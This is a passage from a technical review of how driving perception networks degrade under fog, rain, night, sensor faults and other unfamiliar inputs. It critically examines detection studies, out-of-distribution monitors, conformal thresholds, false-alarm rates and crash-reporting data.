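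Fog is unlikely to have helped the detectors. The foggy Swiss scenes were probably easier than the American test images in some other respect, for instance because the vehicles were larger in the picture. Easier scenes could also hide a real loss from fog. Running the detectors on ACDC's clear photographs of the same places, with labels, would have separated the effect of the weather from the effect of changing datasets. The rain results also need caution, because the study counts 1,661 rainy images, more than the thousand or so in ACDC as first published.

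Losses differed even more between kinds of object than between detectors. Each range below covers all five detectors.

| Class | Examples in training | Fog loss | Rain loss | Snow loss | Night loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 139,549 | 0–11% | 6–15% | 0–0.5% | 22–34% |
| Person | 16,784 | 9–13% | 21–27% | 1–11% | 35–49% |
| Truck | 7,424 | 0–12% | 2–39% | 24–40% | 73–91% |
| Bus | 2,732 | 0% | 51–68% | 45–66% | 77–88% |

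People are the only class on which every detector did worse in fog, by about a tenth, and the averages don't show this. The night images contain only 22 trucks, and each version of YOLO detected five of them. That result is compatible with a true detection rate anywhere from about 8% to 45%, so a decline from the clear-weather rate of 50–59% is likely, but its size is very uncertain. The night images also contain only 57 buses. Trucks and buses together make up less than 3% of the objects at night but determine half of the score. On cars and people, which make up the rest, the detectors' performance fell by between 22% and 49%.

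Mahin and colleagues attribute the stable results for cars to their size and distinctive structure. Buses are larger still, so size cannot be the whole explanation. The training images contained 51 cars for every bus, and a detector with few examples of a class may have learned a rule for it that fails more easily. Swiss buses may also look different from American ones. Detection of buses did not get worse in fog, which is slight evidence against this difference in appearance as the cause, though the foggy images contain only 23 buses.

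The ranking of the architectures is weak evidence too. Faster R-CNN kept the largest share of its clear-weather score, 80% on average, but YOLO11m scored higher in bad weather, 50.9 against 45.0. DETR performed poorly even in clear conditions, but Mahin and colleagues gave every detector the same learning rate and 100 passes through the data, while DETR's developers used a learning rate a tenth as large and trained for several times as long. The study also trained each detector only once, and separately trained copies of one network can differ so much under shift that the gap of one percentage point between YOLOv8m and YOLO11m at night doesn't show which is better.

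### Confidence scores in bad weather

The same study checked whether the detectors' confidence scores still matched how often they were correct. It grouped each detector's boxes by confidence and compared the average confidence in each group with the share of boxes that were correct. If a group has an average confidence of 80% but only 70% of its boxes are correct, its gap is 10 percentage points. The expected calibration error is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of boxes in each group.

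The three versions of YOLO had calibration errors of 1.6 to 2.1 points in clear weather and 1.3 to 1.9 in the other conditions, so their calibration did not get worse. Faster R-CNN's error rose from 20 points in clear weather to between 24 and 28 in the other conditions, and DETR's rose from 44 to between 53 and 58. A change in weather therefore does not always make a detector's confidence unreliable, and a detector's calibration in clear weather was a good guide to its calibration in bad weather.

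Calibration error covers only the boxes that a detector produces, so a detector can have a low error and still miss a vehicle, which a planner could then drive towards. At night, the smallest YOLO found five of the 57 buses, but its calibration error was only 1.4 points. The error also pools all classes, so the many cars outweigh the few buses. If the evaluation keeps many boxes with confidence near zero, almost all of them wrong, their accuracy will closely match their confidence and lower the average error further.

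### A small share of rain in the training data

Manufacturers' training data includes some bad weather, so it matters how much a modest amount helps. *ROVR-Open-Dataset* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence from a related task, estimating the distance to each pixel from a single camera image. Its dataset comes from ordinary driving on three continents. About 11% of the 193,648 training frames were recorded at night and 4% in rain. An estimate counts as accurate if it is within a factor of 1.25 of the distance measured by lidar.

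| Network trained on ROVR | Normal | Night | Rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| VA-DepthNet | 89% | 88% | 87% |
| DCDepth | 88% | 87% | 86% |
| IEBins | 85% | 85% | 70% |

Two of the three networks lost only a couple of points in rain, and none lost more than one point at night. These results fit the view that a condition stops being a serious problem once the training data include a reasonable number of examples of it. However, the third network, IEBins, trained on the same rainy frames and lost 15 points in rain, so such examples do not help every design equally.

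The dataset provides less evidence than its size suggests. The cameras supplied five frames a second, so the 599 rainy test frames amount to about two minutes of driving. Half of them show rural roads, compared with 7% of the test frames in normal conditions. Rain also reduces the number of pixels that can be scored, because wet asphalt returns fewer lidar points and the score can count only pixels with a lidar distance.

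Guo and colleagues also show how much a change of dataset alone can affect accuracy. VA-DepthNet, trained on the older KITTI dataset, was accurate on 98% of measured pixels in KITTI and on 9% in ROVR (15% in another of the paper's comparisons). The camera is probably part of the reason. An object appears larger through a longer lens, so a network that has learned to judge distances with one lens will misjudge them with another. Detecting a car depends less on the lens than measuring its distance does, so the shift between BDD100K and ACDC may be much less damaging. Still, the result is a good reason not to attribute the whole drop in accuracy between two datasets to the weather.

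A car could in principle use a separate network to recognise the weather and then slow down or leave its operational design domain, but such networks have the same difficulty with new data. In *Weather-Aware Domain Adaptation for Street-View Weather Recognition*, Maghsoumi, Atia and Fallah (2026) trained four weather-recognition networks on mostly non-street photographs of clear weather, rain, snow, fog and sand. Average accuracy across the five classes was 94–95% on similar photographs and 58–74% on street images. Further training with unlabelled street images raised accuracy on street images to 79–85%. This may overstate the benefit of the further training, because the researchers used accuracy on the street images to decide when to stop it.

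### When one sensor reports the wrong thing

Combining different types of sensor may make a car less vulnerable, since fog that blocks a camera's view barely affects radar. Dong, Kang and colleagues (2023) tested this for cameras and lidar in *Benchmarking Robustness of 3D Object Detection to Common Corruptions in Autonomous Driving*, applying 27 kinds of artificial damage to the inputs of 24 detectors. Detectors that used only cameras were extremely vulnerable to damaged images, while those that combined cameras and lidar were more robust.

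How much a second sensor helps depends on how it fails. Suppose a camera and a lidar both measure the distance to a stopped car 50 metres ahead. The camera's typical error is 2 metres and the lidar's 0.1 metres. The standard way of combining them weights each reading by one over its squared error, which gives the lidar a weight of 99.75%. If the lidar stops sending data, the system can use the camera alone and still get roughly 50 metres. But if fog reflects the laser and the lidar reports 20 metres, the combined estimate is

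0.9975 × 20 + 0.0025 × 50 = 20.1 metres

The camera was right but had almost no influence. A sensor that is usually excellent does the most harm when it is wrong, unless the system detects the error and lowers the sensor's weight. When two sensors disagree, the system can tell that something is wrong but not which sensor is at fault. A third sensor can resolve the disagreement by majority vote, provided that the same weather has not caused errors in two of the three.

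A neural network that fuses sensors learns how to combine them from its training data instead of applying this formula, and may similarly learn to rely on a sensor because it was usually right. Tao, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-Guided Spatial Attention Fusion for Robust End-to-End Driving under Asymmetric Sensor Degradation*, tested several such networks in the driving simulator CARLA, on 36 routes with an average length of 1.5 kilometres. For each route, the researchers picked one camera fault, such as mud on the lens or overexposure, and one lidar fault, such as a blocked wedge of its view or false returns from dust. They applied the camera fault, the lidar fault or both to every frame of the route.

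The driving score is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty factor that falls with every infraction. The table gives the mean and standard deviation over three runs.

| Design | Camera faulty, lidar clean | Lidar faulty, camera clean | Both faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty sensor alone | 18.4 ± 6.1 | 16.8 ± 6.5 | – |
| Equal-weight fusion | 14.7 ± 5.8 | 16.2 ± 6.0 | 10.8 ± 5.2 |
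| TransFuser | 32.1 ± 7.3 | 36.4 ± 6.8 | 24.5 ± 7.0 |
| VG-SAF | 42.6 ± 5.9 | 44.9 ± 5.4 | 38.2 ± 6.1 |

In the first two columns, equal-weight fusion had one working sensor but did no better than a network that had only the faulty one. TransFuser, an established design that learns which parts of the camera and lidar data to relate to each other, scored roughly twice as high. So a second sensor can help a lot or not at all, depending on how the network combines the two. Because the comparison includes only faulty conditions, it does not show how much of the difference would remain with both sensors clean. Equal-weight fusion may drive worse even then. The lidar-only network also has a handicap unrelated to the faults, because lidar cannot show the colour of a traffic light.

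VG-SAF, the researchers' own design, estimates damage before it combines the sensors' data. During training, a program damages the inputs and records where and how badly. The network learns to output a number V for each part of the input that should rise with the damage there. For most of its outputs, the target for a completely destroyed spot is about 20 times the target for a clean one. The fusion stage multiplies the data from each spot by exp(−ηV), where η is a learned positive constant, and by a second factor that shifts weight towards the sensor with the lower V overall. If mud covers one corner of the lens, the fusion stage suppresses the data from that corner and still uses the rest of the image.

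VG-SAF scored 8.5 to 13.7 points higher than TransFuser in all three conditions, a lead of about two standard errors with three runs each. The test used new routes and some greater severities, but VG-SAF had trained on the same catalogue of faults. The result therefore shows that a network can learn to discount readings damaged in ways its developers anticipated. Tao and colleagues say their tests do not establish that VG-SAF can detect unfamiliar inputs in the real world.

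Two of the results show where the method can go wrong. A shift in the camera's colours raised V to only 1.1 times its clean value, while most other faults raised it at least threefold. In a separate test that damaged both sensors together, the network moved weight from the lidar to the camera as the damage increased. V responded more strongly to lidar damage than to camera damage, so the camera looked reliable by comparison.

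These experiments don't separate the effects of wrong values from those of missing ones, because several of the lidar faults both remove real points and add false ones. A direct test would blank out part of the input in one run, replace the same part with plausible false readings in another, and compare how the system drives.

### Several difficulties at once

Real accidents often combine bad weather with another problem, such as a parked vehicle that hides part of the view. A simulator can produce every combination. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of such combinations at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, using the CARLA simulator. A simulated car approaches a stop sign at 30 miles per hour while five detectors, trained on everyday photographs, process its camera images. The first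 set of tests combined three levels each of cloud, rain, fog, sun direction and sun height with four degrees of obstruction, giving 972 scenarios. A second set added 1,056 scenarios with more extreme weather and more kinds of obstruction.

The detectors pass if their average confidence in the stop sign reaches 0.75 while the car still has room to stop. The study calculates stopping distance in metres as

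s·r/3.6 + s²/(250·f)

where s is the speed in kilometres per hour, r the reaction time in seconds and f the friction of the road. At 30 miles per hour with a reaction time of one second, this gives about 26 metres on dry asphalt. The tests use 25.55 metres throughout.

Many scenarios passed. Fog and darkness were the most damaging weather conditions, and thicker fog lowered confidence at every level of obstruction. The study's abstract mentions "low sun altitude", but the lowest sun in the first set was ten degrees below the horizon, which is night. The next level was 23 degrees above the horizon, so only the second set included glare from a sun just over the horizon.

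The study presents four failures from the first set in detail. In all of them, a parked ambulance partly hides the sign.

| Weather | Distance from the sign at which confidence reached 0.75 |
|---|---|
| Clear, daytime | below 13.6 m |
| Heavy rain, night | about 12.6 m |
| Heavy rain and some cloud, daytime | 11–12 m |
| Cloud, moderate rain and fog, night | 11–12 m |

Vassilev and colleagues attribute the failures in bad weather to the combined effect of weather and obstruction, but their clear-weather case suggests that the obstruction mattered more. In that case, the ambulance alone delayed recognition of the sign until the car was 12 metres past the last point at which it could stop comfortably. Bad weather added another metre or two, which the car covers in less than 0.2 seconds. If the ambulance hides most of the sign until the car is close, bad weather can add little to the delay.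 Measuring a compound effect also requires the result for the same weather without the ambulance. The 972 scenarios include that result, since they cover every combination, but the case studies do not compare it.

In another respect, the study is too lenient about rain, because it uses the dry stopping distance in every scenario. By its own formula and its figure for wet asphalt, a car at 30 miles per hour needs about 51 metres to stop, so in rain the detectors would have to recognise the sign at twice the distance the test requires.

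The average can also be misleading about individual detectors. If four of them are 90% confident and the fifth misses the sign, the average is 0.72 and the scenario fails. Agreement among the detectors does not show that they are right either. In one clear-weather test with the sign's colours, texture and contrast altered, average confidence fell from about 0.65 to 0.15 as the car approached, and the detectors agreed more closely at the lowest point than before the fall.

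A short series of drives with a real vehicle also showed weaker perception in difficult conditions, which supports the direction of the results but not the distances. The simulated images differ from the photographs the five detectors were trained on. A production car would also combine many frames and might have a map that includes the sign.

### An aircraft that follows a painted line

Aircraft taxiing offers a simpler setting, because the network only has to keep the aircraft on the runway's centre line. Boeing developed such a system, and other researchers call its network TaxiNet. *Statistical learning framework for safety and failure analysis*, a joint NASA and Boeing paper by He, Yu and colleagues, tested a version called ACT in a flight simulator. A camera on the wing photographs the runway. The network uses each image to estimate how far the aircraft is from the centre line and how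 far its heading is off, and a simple controller steers the front wheel to correct both.

The network's training images all came from nine in the morning. In clear weather, between about nine and one o'clock, the system usually stayed within 40 feet of the line. After one, its success rate dropped sharply. He and colleagues attribute the drop to the wing's shadow, which then fell across the runway in front of the camera. The shadow appears every sunny afternoon and involves no bad weather or sensor fault, but it was out-of-distribution for a network trained only on morning images.

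The shadow is a plausible explanation, but the time of day also changes the brightness and colour of the whole scene. A more decisive test would keep the afternoon light and remove only the shadow, which some simulators allow. If the aircraft then stayed on the line, the shadow would be responsible.

In a more controlled experiment, the same researchers simulated dirt on the lens by covering part of the image with a black square ten pixels wide, which they moved around. In most positions the square made little difference, but near the horizon and near the front wheel it greatly increased the aircraft's distance from the line. An inspector who found a speck on the lens after an accident would therefore need to know its exact position to judge whether it mattered.

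They also varied brightness and contrast, and in most of the failed runs the aircraft veered left off the runway. In one failure in the same plot, the aircraft never moved because the engine had run out of fuel, which had nothing to do with the camera. An automatic count of failures under altered camera settings would have included this run.

### A forecasting network without the strongest storms

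None of these experiments isolates the effect of missing training examples. Mahin and colleagues, for instance, did not train a second set of detectors with bad weather included, so the detectors' worse performance at night could come from a lack of night images in training or from the darkness itself. To separate these causes, an experimenter has to train the same network twice, with and without the rare cases, and test both versions on those cases.

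*Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2025) tested how removing strong cyclones from the training data affects forecasts by FourCastNet, a network that learns from past weather records to predict the weather. The researchers trained one version on all the data from 1979 to 2015 and another on the same data without tropical cyclones of Categories 3 to 5, which have sustained winds of at least 178 kilometres per hour. They then used both to forecast Category 5 cyclones from 2018 to 2023.

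The two versions were about equally accurate for global weather, so an overall score would not have shown which one was trained without strong storms. That version could not forecast the Category 5 cyclones accurately. Its training data included plenty of weaker cyclones, but it did not extrapolate from them to stronger ones. Both versions were tested on the same storms, so the difference comes from the training data and not from lost information in the input.

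Two further versions were trained without the strong cyclones from just one region, either the North Atlantic or the western Pacific. Both retained some skill at forecasting Category 5 storms in the region left out. Examples of strong storms elsewhere evidently helped, even though the input contains much information about location. By analogy, training a driving network on dense fog from one country may help it in another, while any amount of thin mist may not prepare it for dense fog. This analogy rests on one forecasting network, and testing it would require repeating the experiment with a driving network and fog.

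## Experiments on recognising unfamiliar input in time

A network that fails in fog does less harm if the car detects in time that the network's output is unreliable. A runtime monitor needs a score that tends to be higher for unfamiliar inputs than for familiar ones, and a threshold above which it raises an alarm. Researchers have proposed dozens of such scores, most of them based on one of four ideas.

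### Four ways to score an input

Suppose a network sorts images into K classes. Its last layer gives each class k a raw score z_k, and the softmax formula turns the raw scores into confidences that add up to 1:

p_k = exp(z_k) / [exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K)]

The simplest monitor raises an alarm when the highest of these confidences, the maximum softmax probability, is low. This takes almost no computation, but Hein and colleagues showed that networks can assign very high confidence to inputs unlike anything in their training data.

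A second score, the energy, uses the same raw scores differently:

E = −log[exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K)]

A monitor based on energy treats inputs with low energy as familiar. Unlike softmax, energy depends on the overall level of the raw scores as well as the gaps between them. An image with raw scores of 10, 5 and 5 gets a top softmax confidence of 98.7%, and so does an image with raw scores of 2, −3 and −3. Their energies are about −10 and −2, so the monitor would treat the second image as less familiar. Extreme inputs are still a problem, however, because if one raw score grows without limit, the energy falls without limit and the input looks more and more familiar.

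Distance scores use the layer before the last, whose numbers (features) summarise the image. Engineers run the training images through the network and record the average features μ_c of each class c, along with the covariance Σ, which describes how the features normally vary around those averages. The Mahalanobis distance of a new image with features φ is then

D = smallest value over all classes c of (φ − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (φ − μ_c)

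The covariance scales each deviation by how much the feature typically varies. If the features vary independently, a deviation of 0.5 adds 25 to the distance for a feature that typically varies by 0.1, but only 0.25 for one that typically varies by 1. *Dataset identity, not novelty* (Lee and Kang, 2026) uses a recent version that first scales φ to a length of 1. Another variant measures the distance to the nearest training images instead of the class averages.

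The fourth idea is to train several networks that differ only in their random seeds and see whether they agree. With M networks, average confidences p̄ and the entropy H(p) = −Σ p_k log₂ p_k as a measure of uncertainty,

disagreement = H(p̄) − (1/M) × [H(p₁) + … + H(p_M)]

where p₁ to p_M are the confidences of the individual networks. Suppose two networks judge whether an image shows a car. If both answer 50%, the average is 50% and the disagreement is zero, because the image is equally ambiguous to both. If one answers 99% and the other 1%, the average is again 50%, but the disagreement is 0.92 out of a possible 1. The 50 copies of ResNet-50 that D'Amour and colleagues trained behaved in a way that makes this useful, since pairs of them disagreed about twice as often on unusual photographs as on ordinary ones. The drawback is that the car has to run every network on every frame.

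### Results on standard benchmarks

In an early large study, *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) compared methods for estimating uncertainty. They applied 16 kinds of distortion at five strengths to CIFAR-10 and ImageNet photographs. As the distortion increased, accuracy fell and confidence scores became less reliable. One popular remedy, temperature scaling, divides the network's raw scores by a constant that engineers choose so that confidence matches accuracy on held-out familiar images. It worked well on ordinary test images, but the gap between confidence and accuracy grew significantly under stronger distortion.

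Ensembles of ten networks did best under strong distortion, and five networks provided most of the benefit. Single networks with twice as many filters did no better than the originals, so the advantage did not come simply from size. In a separate test, Ovadia and colleagues showed pictures of letters to networks trained on handwritten digits, and most methods still gave confident answers. These results do not apply to every detector, since the YOLO models that Mahin and colleagues tested in real bad weather stayed about as well calibrated as in clear conditions.

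OpenOOD is the most widely shared benchmark in the field. In *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023), Zhang, Yang and colleagues compare about 40 methods by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar image gets a higher OOD score than a randomly chosen familiar one. Random guessing gives 50%, and perfect separation gives 100%. "Near" test sets contain new classes that are hard to tell from the familiar ones, and "far" sets contain easier cases such as textures. The table gives AUROC in per cent for monitors added to ordinary trained networks.

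| Score | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 88.0 | 90.7 | 76.0 | 85.2 |
| Energy | 87.6 | 91.2 | 75.9 | 89.5 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 84.2 | 89.7 | 55.4 | 74.3 |
| Distance to nearest training images | 90.6 | 93.0 | 71.1 | 90.2 |
| ASH | 75.3 | 78.5 | 78.2 | 95.7 |

ASH removes many of the signals in a late layer and then computes an energy-type score. Of the five, it had the best results on ImageNet and the worst on CIFAR-10, so an engineer could not have picked it from the CIFAR-10 results. Zhang and colleagues found no method that performed best in every test. Their main comparison does not include ensembles of separately trained networks, so it cannot show whether ensembles still have the advantage that Ovadia and colleagues reported when compared with newer scores.

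Stronger networks have since improved the results. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) reports that a large modern classifier reached an AUROC of 96.7% on NINCO, one of OpenOOD's two near sets for ImageNet. It did so with the best of 21 scores, the Mahalanobis distance with features scaled to length 1. The older Mahalanobis distance had performed close to chance on OpenOOD's near sets, so the choice of network and small changes to a score can matter more than the basic idea. But progress is uneven. A detector in *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026), which compares images with written labels, reached 96.7% on textures but only 84.2% on NINCO.

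### A kangaroo or a van in fog

Standard benchmarks count only new classes as unfamiliar. A car needs to detect new kinds of object, such as a kangaroo, but it also needs to detect when fog will make it miss a van. A monitor may do one and fail at the other.

In a second test, Zhang and colleagues added corrupted and restyled photographs of familiar classes to the images that a detector should accept as familiar, because a good new-class detector should still accept a blurred photograph of a dog. The AUROC of most methods fell by more than ten points on the near sets. For the maximum softmax probability, it fell from 76.0% to 60.8%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. *ImageNet-OOD* (2023) found that the detectors it tested rated artificially corrupted photographs of familiar classes as less familiar than photographs of new classes.

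A strong reaction to corruption helps a weather monitor only if the network also fails on the corrupted images. *ImageNet-OOD* therefore distinguishes new-class detection from failure detection, in which a corrupted image counts as unfamiliar only if the classifier gets it wrong. Failure detection is closer to what a driver needs. The detectors in the study by Mahin and colleagues lost almost none of their average score in fog, so a monitor that raised an alarm at every foggy image would often have interrupted a working system.

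The opposite weakness appears on driving data. Several driving benchmarks test whether a method can mark the pixels of unknown objects on the road, but they mostly use clear weather. *Open-set Anomaly Segmentation in Complex Scenarios* (2025) adds rain, low light and other difficult conditions, and reports that Mask2Anomaly, a leading method, did much worse in them. A monitor that finds a lost tyre on a sunny road may therefore miss it in rain, when the driver is also less likely to see it. Driving tests of this kind are still scarce compared with ImageNet tests, and none of the figures above comes from a monitor in a production car.

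### How a benchmark can flatter a monitor

Developers often adjust a monitor on examples of unfamiliar data and then test it on other images from the same collection. This shows that the monitor has not memorised individual images, but it may have learned to recognise the collection, just as the pneumonia network learned to recognise hospitals.

Lee and Kang trained simple linear detectors on the features of 11 ImageNet networks, using familiar images and images from several unfamiliar datasets. The detectors' average AUROC was 98.9% when their training data included other images from the unfamiliar dataset used for testing, and 91.7% when it included none. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar data, AUROC fell from 94.5% to 74.7%, below the 80.8% achieved by a score that used no unfamiliar data.

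Adjusting a single constant on a designated validation dataset caused no such inflation, so modest tuning is harmless. The risk is greater when a detector can learn which familiar classes an image resembles, because unfamiliar datasets differ in which of those classes they resemble. For the same reason, engineers who train a fog monitor on recordings from one valley should test it on fog from elsewhere.

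Most benchmarks take their unfamiliar images from a different collection than the familiar ones, so a detector can raise its score by exploiting differences in photographic style. Rozumnyi and colleagues avoided this in Fi-ImageNet-1k by searching ImageNet's own validation set for photographs that earlier annotators had labelled wrongly and that belong to none of its 1,000 classes. One shows a Denison barb, a small freshwater fish, labelled "electric ray". Annotators checked each candidate and kept 655 images.

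The study sets each monitor's threshold so that it accepts 95% of familiar images, then counts how many unfamiliar ones it also accepts. With the same large classifier and the best score for each dataset, the monitors accepted 1.2% of images in a set of unfamiliar plants, 16.9% in NINCO and 65.0% in the new collection. No combination got below 51% on the new collection, except in a check where the researchers supplied the correct names of the unfamiliar objects and one model accepted only 6%. The model's features evidently contained the information needed to separate the images, but monitors that work without those names could not extract it.

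These images are unusually hard because more than half show close relatives of a familiar class. Dense fog changes the whole picture and should be easier to recognise, while light haze that hides only a distant pedestrian may be closer in difficulty to these images. Figures from different papers also need to be compared with care. Both studies use the abbreviation FPR@95, but OpenOOD counts unfamiliar images as positives, so its FPR@95 is the share of *familiar* images that a monitor rejects when it catches 95% of the unfamiliar ones.

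### When detection cannot be learned

Better scores may not be enough, because theory limits what any training method can guarantee. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) extend their 2022 result in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*. They consider an algorithm that trains only on familiar examples and must then classify familiar inputs and reject inputs from new classes. They call detection learnable if the algorithm's error approaches the lowest error possible for its kind of classifier as the number of examples grows. The error must approach that minimum at a common rate for every pair of familiar and unfamiliar distributions under consideration.

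If every pair is allowed, no algorithm can meet this standard, except in the trivial case where all the classifiers accept and reject the same inputs. This is because the two distributions can overlap. For example, identical blurred images could come from either one. Accepting these images produces fewer errors if unfamiliar inputs are rare, but rejecting them produces fewer if unfamiliar inputs are common. The training examples are the same in both situations, so no algorithm can make the right choice in both.

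Removing all overlap does not always help. Fang and colleagues prove that detection is still not learnable when three conditions hold together:

- For every possible input, at least one of the available classifiers would reject it as unfamiliar.
- The classifiers have a finite VC dimension, the measure of flexibility that appeared in the bound of Ben-David and colleagues.
- There is no finite limit on how many different inputs a classifier can accept as familiar.

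Under these conditions, there are sets of inputs that no available classifier can divide correctly into familiar and unfamiliar. Every classifier therefore makes some mistakes, and the best compromise again depends on how common unfamiliar inputs are. The second condition is realistic because common neural networks usually have a finite VC dimension. This makes the result more surprising, since a finite VC dimension normally makes learning possible in ordinary supervised learning.

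The paper also proves that if the familiar data can come from only finitely many distributions and the inputs are bounded, detection is learnable exactly when a compatibility condition holds. For each familiar distribution, a single classifier must come arbitrarily close to the best possible result both on familiar inputs and on every unfamiliar distribution that might accompany them. Fang and colleagues conclude that detection can succeed when unfamiliar images differ clearly from familiar ones in content and style, but that nobody should expect one algorithm to work everywhere.

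Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, call the existing theory highly pessimistic, given that detection works reasonably well in practice. They relax the requirement of a common rate and show that several negative results then become positive. The two papers are compatible, because a monitor may work well against the fog its developers expected, but the developers cannot promise the same for every unfamiliar input without making assumptions about what those inputs look like. The theorems also concern new classes, so they apply to a familiar van in fog only by analogy.

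### A separate threshold for each kind of weather

In *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026) leave an object detector unchanged and ask how low its confidence threshold must be in each kind of weather to keep missed objects within a chosen limit. A lower threshold keeps more predicted boxes, so the detector misses fewer real objects but reports more false ones.

They use a method called conformal risk control. For one weather condition, they take n labelled images and calculate the average share of objects, R(τ), that the detector misses at threshold τ. They then choose the highest threshold for which

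[n/(n+1)] × R(τ) + 1/(n+1) ≤ α

where α is the permitted share of missed objects, here 20%. The extra term, 1/(n+1), allows for the possibility that the detector misses every object in the next image. The formula guarantees that the expected share of missed objects in a new image is at most α. It holds for any number of calibration images.

The requirement is stricter for smaller samples. With 128 images of fog, the detector may miss up to 19.4% of the objects in those images. The limit falls to 16% with 20 images and to zero with four. With three images no threshold qualifies, so the method cannot guarantee anything about a condition with so few examples.

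On the bad-weather photographs in DAWN, using a separate threshold for each type of weather kept the average share of missed objects between 18.8% and 19.4% on held-out images, with 1.6 to 6.2 false boxes per image. A single threshold for all weather missed 25.1% of objects in fog. On BDD100K, a threshold chosen for clear days missed 28–36% of objects at night. Separate thresholds brought this back to 20%, but the detector then produced 43 to 117 false boxes per image. A planner that treated 117 false boxes as real objects could hardly drive. Changing the threshold also cannot prevent some misses, because the detector never produced a box for 11–18% of the objects, even at the lowest confidence the researchers considered.

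The guarantee assumes exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the new image and the calibration images is equally likely. Weather absent from the calibration images, such as volcanic ash, breaks this assumption, and so does fog much denser than the fog in those images. Theorists can extend the bound by adding an allowance for the distance between the calibration distribution and the new one, but nobody knows that distance for weather that has not yet occurred. If the new weather is different enough, the extended bound allows a miss rate of 100%.

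Even in familiar weather, the guarantee applies to an average over many images. It could still hold if a car missed far more than 20% of objects for several minutes in a particular fog bank. Choosing the right threshold also requires recognising the weather. Taylor and colleagues report that their camera-based weather estimators could not isolate fog, and the weather-recognition networks that Maghsoumi and colleagues tested also performed poorly on street images.

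Taylor and colleagues therefore propose letting the user set λ, the number of false alarms they would accept to avoid one missed object. The system should then keep a box whenever its probability of being real is at least 1/(1 + λ), or 9.1% at λ = 10. A separate model estimates the probabilities from the detector's output and needs no weather label. It was well calibrated on BDD100K, the dataset used to train it, but in DAWN's fog images 17% of the boxes near the 9.1% cut-off were real. The model underestimated their probability by almost half, so the system would discard some boxes that it should keep under the user's chosen λ. The researchers plan to add a guarantee for each weather condition but have not finished that part of the work.

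### Why most alarms are false

The rarity of bad conditions creates a further problem, even for an excellent monitor. Suppose a monitor catches 95% of degraded camera frames and raises a false alarm on 5% of good ones, and 1 frame in 1,000 is degraded. A million frames then contain 1,000 degraded frames and 999,000 good ones:

| | Frames | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Degraded | 1,000 | 950 |
| Good | 999,000 | 49,950 |
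| Total | 1,000,000 | 50,900 |

Only 950 of the 50,900 alarms, about 2%, are true. At 30 frames a second, the monitor would raise 1.5 false alarms every second. The same arithmetic applies to any monitor that warns drivers about poor camera visibility, including Tesla's degradation detection. Drivers may stop responding to a warning that is almost always wrong.

The assumed monitor is better than most real ones. If the scores of good and degraded frames follow bell curves of equal width, its AUROC is 99%, higher than any figure in the OpenOOD table above. With a higher threshold, the monitor raises fewer false alarms but misses more degraded frames. For half of its alarms to be true, the threshold must be high enough that only 0.05% of good frames trigger an alarm. The monitor then catches 50% of the degraded frames, down from 95%.

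A higher threshold also delays the warning. Suppose fog thickens steadily for 20 seconds, and the average score rises from its level for good frames to its level for degraded ones. The average crosses the original threshold after 10 seconds and the higher one after 20. A car at 90 kilometres an hour travels 250 metres between the two crossings, though some frames will cross earlier because of random variation.

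Designers can also require several alarms in a row. Successive frames show nearly the same scene, though, so a reflection that triggers one false alarm will probably trigger the next. Five false alarms in a row are therefore more likely than the roughly 1 in 3 million expected if errors were independent, and the monitor needs a longer run of frames to rule them out. A few extra seconds may be acceptable when fog builds up gradually, but not when a car leaves a tunnel and faces a low sun.

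Other information, such as the weather forecast or the time of day, can make alarms more likely to be true without delaying them. If 1 frame in 10 is degraded, as might happen on a foggy morning, 68% of the same monitor's alarms are true at its original threshold. The monitor could therefore use a lower threshold when degraded frames are more likely. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* says a runtime monitor should check such contextual data as well as the sensor data and the network's output.

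The acceptable number of false alarms depends on how the car responds to an alarm. With 53 false alarms for every true one, responding is worthwhile only if missing a degraded frame does at least 53 times as much harm as a false alarm. Leaving a slightly larger gap to the car ahead might meet that condition, but sudden braking or an urgent demand that the driver take over probably would not. The strongest responses therefore require the highest alarm thresholds, which leave the least time to act.

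## Evidence from vehicles on the road

Cars on public roads encounter real fog, low sun and floodwater, so data from them avoid the main weakness of artificial tests but lack the controls. A car that crashes in fog may also be running old software on an unfamiliar road with an inattentive driver. Most of the public evidence comes from fleet statistics and from the US regulator NHTSA's files on suspected defects.

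### Crash counts without mileage

Abdel-Aty and Ding (2024) made an early attempt to compare automated and human driving under different conditions. *A matched case-control analysis of autonomous vs human-driven vehicle accidents* compares 2,100 crashes of vehicles with automated driving or driver-assistance systems with 35,113 crashes of human-driven vehicles. Vehicles with automated driving systems had lower odds of a crash than human-driven vehicles in most situations, but their odds were 5.25 times as high at dawn or dusk and 1.98 times as high in turns.

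The figure for dawn and dusk is weaker evidence of trouble with low light than it seems, because the study has no mileage data. A medical case-control study compares people who have a disease with people who do not, but both groups here consist of crashes, so the study compares only the mix of crashes in each group. Suppose an automated fleet crashes as often per mile as human drivers at dusk and a fifth as often at other times. If both do the same share of their driving at dusk, the odds ratio for dusk is about 5, although the fleet never crashes more often per mile than human drivers. A fleet that did more of its driving at dusk would also have a high ratio. Matching similar crashes removes some differences between the groups but does not make up for the missing mileage. The study also describes software that is now several years old.

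To calculate a crash rate for dusk or fog, researchers need the miles driven in those conditions, but US reporting rules do not require manufacturers to provide them. Under NHTSA's Standing General Order of 2021, manufacturers must report certain crashes in which a driver-assistance or automated driving system was active during the crash or in the 30 seconds before it. Senator Markey's office noted in a letter to NHTSA (2026) that manufacturers do not have to report how many vehicles they operate or how far these travel. NHTSA has described the order as a way to detect defects early and as unsuited to comparing companies.

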